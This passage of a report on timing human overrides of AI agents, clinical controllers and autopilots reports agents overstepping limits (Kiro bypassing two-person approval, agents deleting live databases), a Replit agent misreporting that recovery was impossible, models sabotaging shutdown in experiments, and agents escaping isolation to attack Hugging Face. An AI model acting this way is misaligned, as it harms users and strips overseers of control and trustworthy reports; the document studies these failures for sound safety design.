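| Permission mode | The user switches it, the company changes the default, or the software falls back to another mode | Usually a label or menu on the screen |
| Saved permissions | The user clicks "don't ask again" or edits a file | A list in the settings, but during the task only the absence of a prompt |
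| What a password or token allows | The service that issued it sets or changes its powers | Often nothing until the agent uses it |
| Instructions in the agent's memory | Compaction shortens or drops them | The original message in the chat, but often not the summary the model reads |
| Subtasks given to other agents | One agent writes new instructions for another | At best a long log |

A chat window shows what the user has entered, much as a cockpit's mode control panel shows what the pilot has selected. Yue could probably have scrolled up and found her instruction to wait, even if the model was no longer receiving it. To see which instructions were still in effect, she would have needed something like the flight mode annunciator, which shows the autopilot's active modes. Pilots often miss changes on the annunciator, so a display alone might not have been enough.

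Permissions can also pass from a person to an agent without anyone noticing. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug in December 2025. Changes to the live system normally needed approval from two people, but the inherited access let Kiro bypass this requirement. Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, which took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

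Handing work to other agents makes the current state of a task harder to follow. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five agents, each with its own role. To find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a supervisor would need half an hour to read them.

### How often people approve and interrupt

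Users give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how people used the agent in late 2025 and early 2026. It counted interruptions per turn. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| | Newer users | More experienced users |
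|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action runs without approval | About 20% | More than 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring. This is plausible, since someone who approves every command has less need to interrupt. But people who reach hundreds of sessions may have worked differently from the start, so the comparison doesn't prove that experience changed them. It also doesn't show whether interruptions came in time. Few interruptions seem to have been emergencies. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

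The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so someone who looks away for the first minute of a turn will miss the chance to interrupt it more than half the time. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Turns that long require sustained attention, and in the monitoring research on pilots and others, performance could decline after as little as 15 minutes.

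On complex tasks, the agent also paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These pauses can help when an instruction is unclear, but they would not have helped PocketOS, where the agent deleted the volume without asking.

Agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models seem to get less supervision when the work is harder. On the simplest tasks, 87% of actions had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

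Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to run commands or take other individual actions, according to Anthropic's August announcement. This doesn't prove they were careless, because most of the requests were probably safe. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission prompts switched off.

In a controlled experiment reported in the same announcement, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

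An approval step gives the supervisor as much time as they want, so the probability of a late response is zero. The probability of failure in the earlier formula then depends only on q, the probability that the supervisor misses or misjudges the problem. Here q was about 86%. More time would not have helped the testers unless it made them read the requests more carefully.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so real users may do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting auto mode as the replacement for these prompts. In the same experiment, the checking program blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. Human reviewers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

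Users were much more critical of plans than of individual actions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. A plan arrives less often and shows the user what the agent intends to do, whereas a single command may make little sense alone. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they would spot a dangerous one.

### Two critiques of human oversight

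Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. A user wants to get a task done but must also judge whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and results faster than the user can review them, so the user starts taking shortcuts. In one study they cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Users also get less practice at the work itself, which is Bainbridge's argument applied to office work and programming.

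Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge's control rooms did not have. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may produce more of them, making mistakes harder for the next user to spot. The paper doesn't measure this effect.

The evidence for the rest of the argument is mixed. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people stop checking carefully during a long session. It is less clear that supervisors lose their skills over months. The evidence for that includes users' accounts of their own experience and a study that measured brain connectivity in people writing essays with a chatbot. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than beginners, which is hard to reconcile with a steady loss of attention. But they also approve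 fewer actions beforehand, which leaves them more to interrupt.

Repeated tests of the same supervisors could help settle this. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether people catch them, much as Bye proposed for nuclear operators. They also recommend that users write down their own judgment before they see the agent's, review related changes together, and regularly do some of the work without AI. They acknowledge that monitoring supervisors this closely is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to evaluate staff.

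Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, so the two critiques aren't independent. Passi and Singh argue that developers add pause buttons and approval prompts because these are easier to build than a clear account of what an agent is doing. A person can intervene in time only if they understand the agent, can see the relevant part of its work and can control it. Otherwise, the user is mainly there to take the blame.

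One example comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on research tasks. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged the results across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The team found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. A stop button would not have helped, because nobody had seen a reason to press it.

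In another task, the agent had to work out when a fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher looked at a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move alternately when a fly walks. If they don't, the researcher can see at a glance, without reading the log, that something is wrong with the analysis. But the graph could still look normal if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame. The fieldwork covers a single laboratory where the team mostly examines the agents' work afterwards, so it provides little evidence of how quickly people could catch such mistakes while an agent is running.

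### When prompts, logs and backups are enough

The case for ordinary safeguards is that most agent tasks don't need a fast override. If an agent spoils a draft report or some code, the user can usually return to an earlier version. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Better tools could also make supervision easier. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this, but reply that explanations and logs help only if people still have the attention and knowledge to use them.

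Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions. Claude classified the actions one at a time and could not always see what happened afterwards. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on details that neither the agent nor its user can see. At Railway, a deletion made through the website could be undone, but the same deletion made through the software interface took effect immediately.

Approval prompts are most useful when they are rare and concern something the user can judge. A prompt that read "Delete the live database and all its backups?" would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but one containing only the volume's identification code might not have. The user might have approved either prompt after 50 routine requests.

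Logs help people find out what happened and what they need to repair, and they are more reliable than the agent's own explanation. Crane published a "confession" in which the PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken, but the model wrote it after the event. Passi and Singh warn that such accounts can be incomplete or wrong. A log of the actual commands avoids this problem, but someone still has to read it while the actions can be reversed.

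Backups work best when the agent can't delete them. They can replace lost data but can't undo effects on other people. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed someone from a waiting list while testing a booking system and then could not restore their place. In another case, a financial company's agent exported 45,000 customer records without an approval step. The company still had the records, but it could not take back the exported copies.

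## Overriding AI agents in clinical care

A company can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but a doctor usually can't undo a dose once the drug is in a patient's blood. Whether an override comes in time therefore depends partly on how long the drug keeps acting.

Some clinical devices measure a patient and adjust treatment continuously, for example by changing a pump's dose every few seconds. If one fails, its supervisor may have only minutes to intervene. Software agents instead order or renew drugs, answer messages, or decide which patients a clinician should see first. A wrong order from an agent may not cause harm for hours, but it might go unchecked in that time.

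### What is in use in 2026

Most AI in healthcare still acts only when a person starts or supervises it, according to *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026). The 25 German clinicians interviewed for the study expected agents that act more independently to take over routine paperwork, but also to give staff more monitoring and checking to do.

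Some insulin pumps and ventilators already adjust treatment by themselves. Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, cite these devices as precedents for their blood pressure system, which they have not yet tried on people. Agents that act across a whole course of treatment are mostly still ideas. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, propose agents for kidney care that would follow a patient's test results for years and carry out some actions within set limits.

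| System | What it does | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop insulin pump | Measures blood sugar and adjusts insulin | In use |
| Ventilator with automated settings | Adjusts breathing support | In use |
| Sriram and colleagues' controller | Measures blood pressure and adjusts a drug | Tests on a computer, on a bench and in two pigs |
| Doctronic's chatbot | Renews existing prescriptions | Pilot in Utah |
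| Kidney-care agents | Triage messages, coordinate referrals and take limited actions | Proposal |

### How automatic blood-pressure control works

A patient in shock has dangerously low blood pressure. Nurses often raise it by pumping norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, into a vein. They read the monitor, change the pump's rate and check the monitor again. In a study that Sriram and colleagues cite, intensive care nurses who followed detailed instructions needed a median of 32 minutes to reach the target blood pressure. An automatic controller uses the monitor's readings to set the pump's rate.

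The controller uses the mean arterial pressure, which is the average pressure over a heartbeat, measured through a thin tube in an artery. Guidelines for shock generally recommend at least 65 millimeters of mercury (mmHg). Every five seconds, the controller compares the measured pressure with the target and sets the pump's rate:

u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e(t)dt + Kd·de(t)/dt

Here u is the rate, e is the gap between the target and the measured pressure, and the three K values are weights that engineers choose. The first term responds to the current gap. The second grows while the gap lasts, which helps with patients who respond weakly to the drug. The third slows the correction as the pressure approaches the target.

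Suppose Kp is 0.3, Ki is 0.01 and Kd is zero. If the pressure has been 10 mmHg too low for a minute, the rate is 0.3 × 10 + 0.01 × 600 = 9 micrograms per minute. If the gap lasts another minute, the rate rises to 15. The formula would raise the dose the same way if the pressure were normal but a faulty sensor showed it as low.

Cruise control uses the same kind of formula, which is decades old and has little in common with a language model. But a clinician has to supervise the formula much as a user supervises an AI agent.

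In the first pig, the controller used norepinephrine to raise the blood pressure. The pressure came within 5 mmHg of the target after 2.25 minutes on average, but stayed in that range only 57% of the time. The pig was undergoing major surgery and had probably lost a lot of blood, which norepinephrine can't replace. In the second pig, the controller used another drug, clevidipine, to lower the pressure. The pressure reached the target range in about one minute and stayed there 94% of the time. Nobody has compared the controller with a nurse on similar patients, so these times don't show that the controller is faster.

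### Why switching off the controller may not be safe

Sriram and colleagues expect clinicians to override the controller if it loses power, warns of a broken component or fails to reach the target pressure. In the last case, the clinician has to work out whether the equipment is faulty or the patient is getting sicker.

They recommend that the system show when it is working normally and give specific alerts for unexpected pressures or doses. Existing pumps can sound an alarm if they lose power or a tube is blocked, but someone has to be close enough to hear it.

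A sensor error may trigger none of the pressure alerts. The pressure sensor has to be level with the patient's heart. If a nurse raises the bed by 20 centimeters and leaves the sensor where it was, the reading will be about 15 mmHg too high. The controller then reduces the norepinephrine until the monitor shows 65 again, but the patient's actual pressure is about 50.

The controller soon brings the reading back to the target. Without it, the monitor would have kept showing 80 instead of 65, and a nurse might have wondered why. The autopilots in Beringer and Harris's simulator similarly hid a trim failure by holding the elevator against it. The main clue on the equipment is the falling dose, so an alert for unexpected doses would be more useful here than one for unexpected pressures. A clinician might also notice that the patient looks worse than the monitor suggests, or check the pressure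 with an arm cuff.

In a database of 10,518 voluntarily reported anesthesia incidents, equipment for measuring arterial pressure caused 27. The sensor was at the wrong height in six of those, and one of the six patients had low blood pressure that nobody recognized and several organs failed.

Once a clinician suspects the controller, the obvious override is to switch it off. But a patient in shock still needs norepinephrine, and half of the drug is gone about 2.4 minutes after the pump stops. Suppose that a patient's pressure would be 45 mmHg without the drug and is 70 with it. If the effect fades as fast as the drug does, the pressure t minutes after the pump stops is:

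P(t) = 45 + 25 × 2^(−t/2.4)

It falls to 55 in 3.2 minutes. Switching off the controller is therefore safe only if someone immediately sets the dose by hand.

Sriram and colleagues suggest a "safe mode" in which the pump switches to a fixed rate within set limits and sounds loud alarms. This should work if the controller loses its pressure reading, because the last dose was probably about right. But after the bed moved, the last dose would have been too low, and a fixed rate could keep it too low.

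### Insulin keeps acting after the pump stops

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures blood sugar and a pump adjusts the insulin dose. The pump delivers the insulin under the skin, and it gradually enters the blood. If the pump delivers too much, stopping it prevents a larger overdose but doesn't remove the insulin already in the body.

The table shows how much of each drug remains after a pump stops. The figures for norepinephrine and clevidipine use half-lives from Sriram and colleagues, and the one-hour half-life for insulin is an assumption for illustration.

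| Time after the pump stops | Norepinephrine | Clevidipine | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 24% | 3% | 94% |
| 10 minutes | 6% | 0.1% | 89% |
| 1 hour | Almost none | Almost none | 50% |

A patient whose blood sugar is dropping has to stop the pump and eat or drink sugar, because stopping the pump does not remove the insulin already delivered. The Nagoya crew had a similar problem, since disconnecting the autopilots would not have moved the stabilizer back.

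Too little insulin is also dangerous, and the patient may not realize that the pump has effectively stopped. According to Sriram and colleagues, patients with closed-loop systems spend more time at their target blood sugar and are less likely to fall into a coma from low blood sugar. But they have a higher, though still small, risk of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by too little insulin. Researchers attribute the higher risk to faults in the tubing and needle that deliver the insulin, not to the control formula.

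### How Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions, according to state officials quoted by Medical Economics (2026). The system is a chatbot from the telehealth company Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025, waives some state rules for 12 months. It lets the chatbot renew prescriptions for drugs on an approved list for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a new drug or change a treatment.

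The patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it works, what side effects it has and what else they take. It must pass the case to a doctor if the patient reports worrying symptoms or if two drugs might interact. The pilot program excludes higher-risk drugs and drugs that require regular laboratory tests.

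The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, said that a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), doctors were still reviewing all prescription renewals in July, and Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

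Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. After a second doctor had reviewed the others, at least one doctor had approved 97%. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, as TechTarget reports. For every 1,000 requests, this works out as follows:

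| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| The AI passes the case to a doctor | 280 |
| The AI recommends renewal and the first doctor agrees | 655 |
| Only the second doctor agrees | 43 |
| Neither doctor agrees | 22 |

If the doctors' review ended and nothing else changed, those 22 renewals would go straight to a pharmacy. Most might be harmless, since the state's status report describes earlier disagreements as carrying no risk or a minor to moderate one. But the sample was small, and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. We also can't tell from the numbers how carefully they checked. If 3% of an AI's recommendations are wrong, a doctor who catches every mistake will agree 97% of the time, and one who approves everything will agree 100%. The American College of Physicians objects to renewals without a doctor's review and argues that agreement rates alone do not prove the AI is safe to use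 independently.

In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), acknowledges that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter, and ABC News reports that they wanted the program halted. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the experiment had grown to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

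A doctor who reviews a renewal may be missing the same information as the AI. In May, the state's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should need access to the health record kept by the patient's usual doctor. The chatbot can't measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a drug that lowers it, but a pharmacist can, as a source in Drug Topics (2026) points out. If renewals become fully automated, the pharmacist may be the last professional who can stop a wrong renewal before the patient takes the drug.

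### A fast failure and a slow one

In the fast case, the tube carrying norepinephrine becomes blocked, and the patient's blood pressure falls from 70 to 55 mmHg in 3.2 minutes. We assume that 55 mmHg is the lowest pressure the clinicians will accept.

In the slow case, a hospital's ordering agent orders a blood thinner at 2 p.m. for a patient who started bleeding at noon. The nurse is due to give the first dose at 8 p.m., so there are six hours to override the order. All the numbers here are assumptions except the half-life of norepinephrine.

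| Step | Blocked norepinephrine | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| The system signals the failure | 20 seconds | No signal |
| Someone notices | 60 seconds for a nurse to reach the bed | 30 minutes if a pharmacist checks new orders, or 18 hours if nobody looks until the morning round |
| They diagnose the problem | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| They act | 45 seconds | 2 minutes |
| The action takes effect | 60 seconds | Immediately |
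| Time required | 215 seconds | 37 minutes, or about 18 hours |
| Time available | 190 seconds | 6 hours |

The nurse is 25 seconds too late. A nurse already in the room who noticed the alarm in 10 seconds would need 165 seconds and have 25 to spare. Hospitals can make it more likely that a nurse acts in time by keeping someone close to the patient, having a second pump ready or making the pump detect blockages sooner.

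Catching the wrong order in time depends on whether someone has the task of comparing it with the patient's notes before 8 p.m. It hardly matters whether the pharmacist takes five minutes or 20 to read them. The nurse who gives the dose might compare them, but might also assume that somebody already had. Cancelling the order at the morning round would be 12 hours too late for the first dose, but could still prevent the second.

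Language models typically lack this signal. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with automatic landing systems, whose manufacturers specify the maximum crosswind for their use. It describes as an open question whether engineers can give language models similar limits.

### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

A check helps only if the person doing it recognizes the mistake. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for breast images. They saw a suggested rating for each image and believed it came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

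| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The suggestions can't explain all of these errors, because the same group also misrated about 18% of images when the suggestion was right.

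The researchers made up the AI system, and it was wrong in 30% of the later cases, so we can't infer from the percentages how radiologists would do with a real product. A more reliable product would make fewer mistakes, but radiologists would also have less reason to check it, as pilots do with reliable cockpit automation.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* found a similar problem among 223 health professionals making simulated diagnoses. Correct AI advice helped them considerably, but wrong advice made them less accurate than at baseline. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions took away much of that improvement.

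*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomized trial, had better results. General cardiologists reported that 6.5% of the AI's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning statements the model had made up. Cardiologists overseeing the AI caught most of them and made fewer errors overall with its help. The 6.5% may be too low because it leaves out any hallucinations the cardiologists missed.

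One possible reason for the difference is that some of the cardiology errors were easy to check. In one case, the AI mentioned a feature of a heart scan that wasn't in the scan report, so a doctor could catch the error by reading the report. A radiologist who doubts a suggested rating has to judge the image again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that explanations don't consistently solve this problem and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In contrast, most of the automation studies Wickens reviewed found that transparency reduced the harm from failures.

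### Whether clinicians lose skills

Clinicians may also get worse at the work itself, just as pilots get worse at some of the thinking that automation does for them. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

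The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Ong and colleagues consider this fall of 6.0 percentage points large enough to affect patients' risk of cancer.

The study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier in the second period. It also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention because they were used to the AI's markings. Three months is too short to tell whether the effect grows or fades. The study measured how well doctors worked without AI, but didn't test whether they could spot its mistakes.

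In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) suggest regular "AI-off" tests for trainee surgeons. Trainees would make their own diagnosis and plan before seeing the AI's, then explain what the AI added and where it might be wrong. A trainee who always sees the AI's answer first may learn to check answers without learning to produce them. The article is an editorial and does not test whether the method works.

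### The proposals in "Flight rules for clinical AI"

Ong and colleagues, a group of eye specialists and aviation experts, want medicine to borrow more from how airlines train pilots. They make five proposals:

- Hospitals should measure how well clinicians work without AI and consider requiring a minimum amount of unaided practice.
- Trainees should learn to reason independently before they use AI.
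- The profession should agree on what clinicians need to know about AI.
- Clinicians should practice in simulations where the AI fails, and hospitals that use AI routinely should sometimes take it away without notice.
- Clinicians should understand how a system works in practice, so that they know when to stop relying on it.

The colonoscopy study supports testing clinicians without AI, because a hospital that never does this won't notice if their unaided skills decline. But a radiologist who reads mammograms well alone may still accept a wrong suggestion from the AI. Simulations with deliberate AI errors test for this more directly. Ong and colleagues also suggest tracking how often clinicians agree with the AI, but, as in Utah, a high agreement rate would not show how carefully they had checked its suggestions.

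The last proposal draws on a rule that pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing should reduce it step by step or disconnect it and fly by hand. A clinician who disconnected a norepinephrine controller without taking over the dose could make the patient worse within minutes. Training for such a device would have to include choosing a dose quickly from an unreliable reading.

All five proposals aim to help clinicians recognize and handle failures better. They could speed up the diagnosis in the blocked-tube example, but they would not bring the nurse closer to the bed or make the drug last longer. The article also argues by analogy and does not test whether the proposals reduce harm to patients.

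### The objection that patients are not aircraft

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that patients vary more than aircraft and that healthcare has weaker and more fragmented oversight than aviation. The variation among patients limits how well a hospital can calculate in advance whether an override will come too late. An aircraft manufacturer can measure how long a model takes to climb after the pilot adds thrust, but two patients can respond very differently to the same drug.

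The blocked tube shows how much this matters. Three patients may all have a pressure of 70 mmHg while the pump is running but depend on the drug to different degrees:

| Pressure without norepinephrine | Time until the pressure falls to 55 |
|---|---|
| 50 mmHg | 288 seconds |
| 45 mmHg | 190 seconds |
| 35 mmHg | 116 seconds |

The nurse who needs 215 seconds would reach only the first patient in time, while the nurse already in the room, who needs 165 seconds, would be in time for the first two. Neither could help the third, although the monitor showed the same pressure for all three patients. A single response time would therefore be misleading, but a hospital could still plan for its most dependent patients, as Haworth and colleagues plan for slow crews.

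Variation between patients also makes it harder to stop clinicians from overriding safeguards. Many infusion pumps have built-in dose limits, and Sriram and colleagues cite a study that found errors in 60% of infusions, including cases where staff bypassed these limits, though most of the errors caused no harm. A nuclear plant can prevent operators from cancelling emergency cooling because cooling the core is almost always right. But an unusually sick patient may need a dose above the limit, so a pump that never allowed one could cause harm.

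Hospitals could fix some of the other differences. European airline pilots must spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years, whereas eye surgeons who practice for a serious complication often do so without a regular schedule. Medicine does collect reports of equipment failures, as in the anesthesia database, but reporting is voluntary, so the database can't be used to work out how often such failures happen.

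The objection is weaker for agents that place orders, because a hospital can hold most orders until someone has checked them, whatever the patient's condition. In *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) review proposals to automate routine tasks, require approval for critical ones and make an agent's actions reversible. They also warn that when several agents work together, human oversight can become a formality and people may discover harmful actions late.

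## Which findings transfer and how to write an override rule

A finding about pilots or reactor operators applies to AI agents only if the reason behind it also applies. The three-second delay in autopilot tests, for instance, is based on a trained pilot who is watching the aircraft, so it doesn't carry over to someone who starts a coding agent and leaves the room.

| Finding from aviation and nuclear power | Does it hold for AI agents? |
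|---|---|
| An override fails if the time required is longer than the time available | Yes |
| Pilots need three seconds to respond, and reactor operators 30 minutes | No |
| Supervisors miss changes of mode | Yes, and an agent's modes are often harder to see |
| Supervisors check reliable automation less carefully | Probably, but the measured rates don't carry over |
| Supervisors can misdiagnose a failure even with plenty of time | Yes |
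| People may start a protective action but not cancel it | For the agent itself, yes. For people, only in some cases |

### What transfers from cockpits and control rooms

Comparing the time an override requires with the time available doesn't depend on anything specific to aircraft or reactors. If an agent can delete a database in nine seconds and its supervisor needs 40 seconds to stop it, the override will come too late.

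The three-second and 30-minute figures don't transfer to agents. The FAA gave no measurements to support its three seconds, even for pilots, and ONR's 30 minutes suits plants whose safety systems can work alone for that long. No single figure would suit all agents, because some can do permanent harm within a second and others can run all day without touching anything important. A figure set for one agent would also go out of date, because a new model that works twice as fast may halve the time available to a supervisor who is no faster.

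Hidden modes are probably a bigger problem with agents than with autopilots. In 38 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or was about to do. One user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos was gone. An attacker tricked a trading agent into queuing transfers, and nobody saw the pending instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet. Pilots have an annunciator and are trained to read it. Wang and colleagues note that research on mode errors dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions, not with ordinary users who describe open-ended tasks in their own words.

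The general pattern in the monitoring research applies to people supervising AI agents, but the measured rates do not. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on, which fits the findings about pilots. But the finding that pilots failed to look at about a third of mode changes within 20 seconds comes from particular displays and crews, so anyone who deploys an agent has to measure how often the people supervising it miss a failure.

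Misdiagnosis may also be worse, because the agent often describes its own failure. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible, according to *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026). A user who believed that report would not have tried to restore the data. The valve light at Three Mile Island also misled operators, but other instruments pointed to a leak. A user who relies only on the agent's messages has nothing to compare them with.

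### Who may stop an agent and who may restart it

In AI systems, the ban on cancelling a protective action should apply first to the agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran 13 models through more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Most became more likely to resist when the researchers moved that instruction into the system prompt, which takes priority over the user's messages.

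These dilemmas were artificial, so they don't show how often agents resist in normal use. In a benchmark of more realistic situations, the rate was about 16%. But a designer can act on the finding without knowing the true rate. Perez points out that ordinary software carries out the model's commands, so people can stop the agent by revoking its password or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends that developers build shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with them.

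The ban is harder to justify for people. Cancelling emergency cooling is almost always wrong, but restarting a paused agent may be right, for instance if it was paused after moving half of a company's customer records. A better rule lets people suspend a protection for a limited time. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes truck drivers who switch off their automatic brakes near highway entrances, where merging cars cause needless braking. Some forget to switch them back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the brakes for a set time and then signals that they are working again. An agent's permission to run commands without asking could likewise expire at the end of the task.

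The rule also has to name someone whose job is to stop the agent. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a transit station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. He died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button beside them, though anyone could use it without expertise.

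An agent that obeys everyone is dangerous too. In another case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator privileges. A company could let many people pause an agent, since a pause is usually harmless, but it should check the identity of anyone who wants to do more.

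### How agents differ from aircraft and reactors

An aircraft manufacturer can list the ways an autopilot might fail and test the worst of them. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose agent, which can combine its tools in ways its developers did not foresee. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby and the agent bought a dozen for about $31.

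Engineers also have no physical model of how much time a human has to override an AI agent. They can use an aircraft's speed and acceleration to calculate how much height it will lose in two seconds, but they have no equation for how long it will take a coding agent to come across a password that lets it delete the backups.

One person may also supervise many agents. Suppose a supervisor watches ten agents in turn for 15 seconds each, and so returns to each agent every 150 seconds. A failure at a random moment then goes unseen for more than a minute on average, even if the supervisor recognizes it as soon as they look at that agent.

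Stopping an agent in one place may leave it running elsewhere. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a security test, Perez reports. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents four days later.

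In other ways, software is easier to protect. An agent can usually pause between two commands, but an aircraft can't pause in flight. The agent can work on a copy of a database, and the user can compare the copy with the original before replacing anything. Engineers can repeat a failure hundreds of times on test data at little cost.

Software can also sometimes give an earlier warning. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If each step takes two seconds, the warning comes about seven seconds ahead. Most people could not read it and respond in that time, but a program could pause the agent and then call someone.

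### Writing the rule

An override rule should cover one agent in one setup. Wang and colleagues found that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how much it does before a person is next involved. A company therefore needs to review the rule when it changes the model, the tools, the permissions or the supervisor's other duties.

An override rule begins with a specific harm and a limit. Someone can calculate a deadline for preventing "the company permanently loses more than 100 customer records," but "the agent makes a mistake" is too vague for that. Some harms need a different kind of check. An agent from the software company Lovable wrote an access control that let in the people it should have blocked, and the flaw went unnoticed in more than 170 apps. A faster stop button would not have helped, but testing the apps before release might have.

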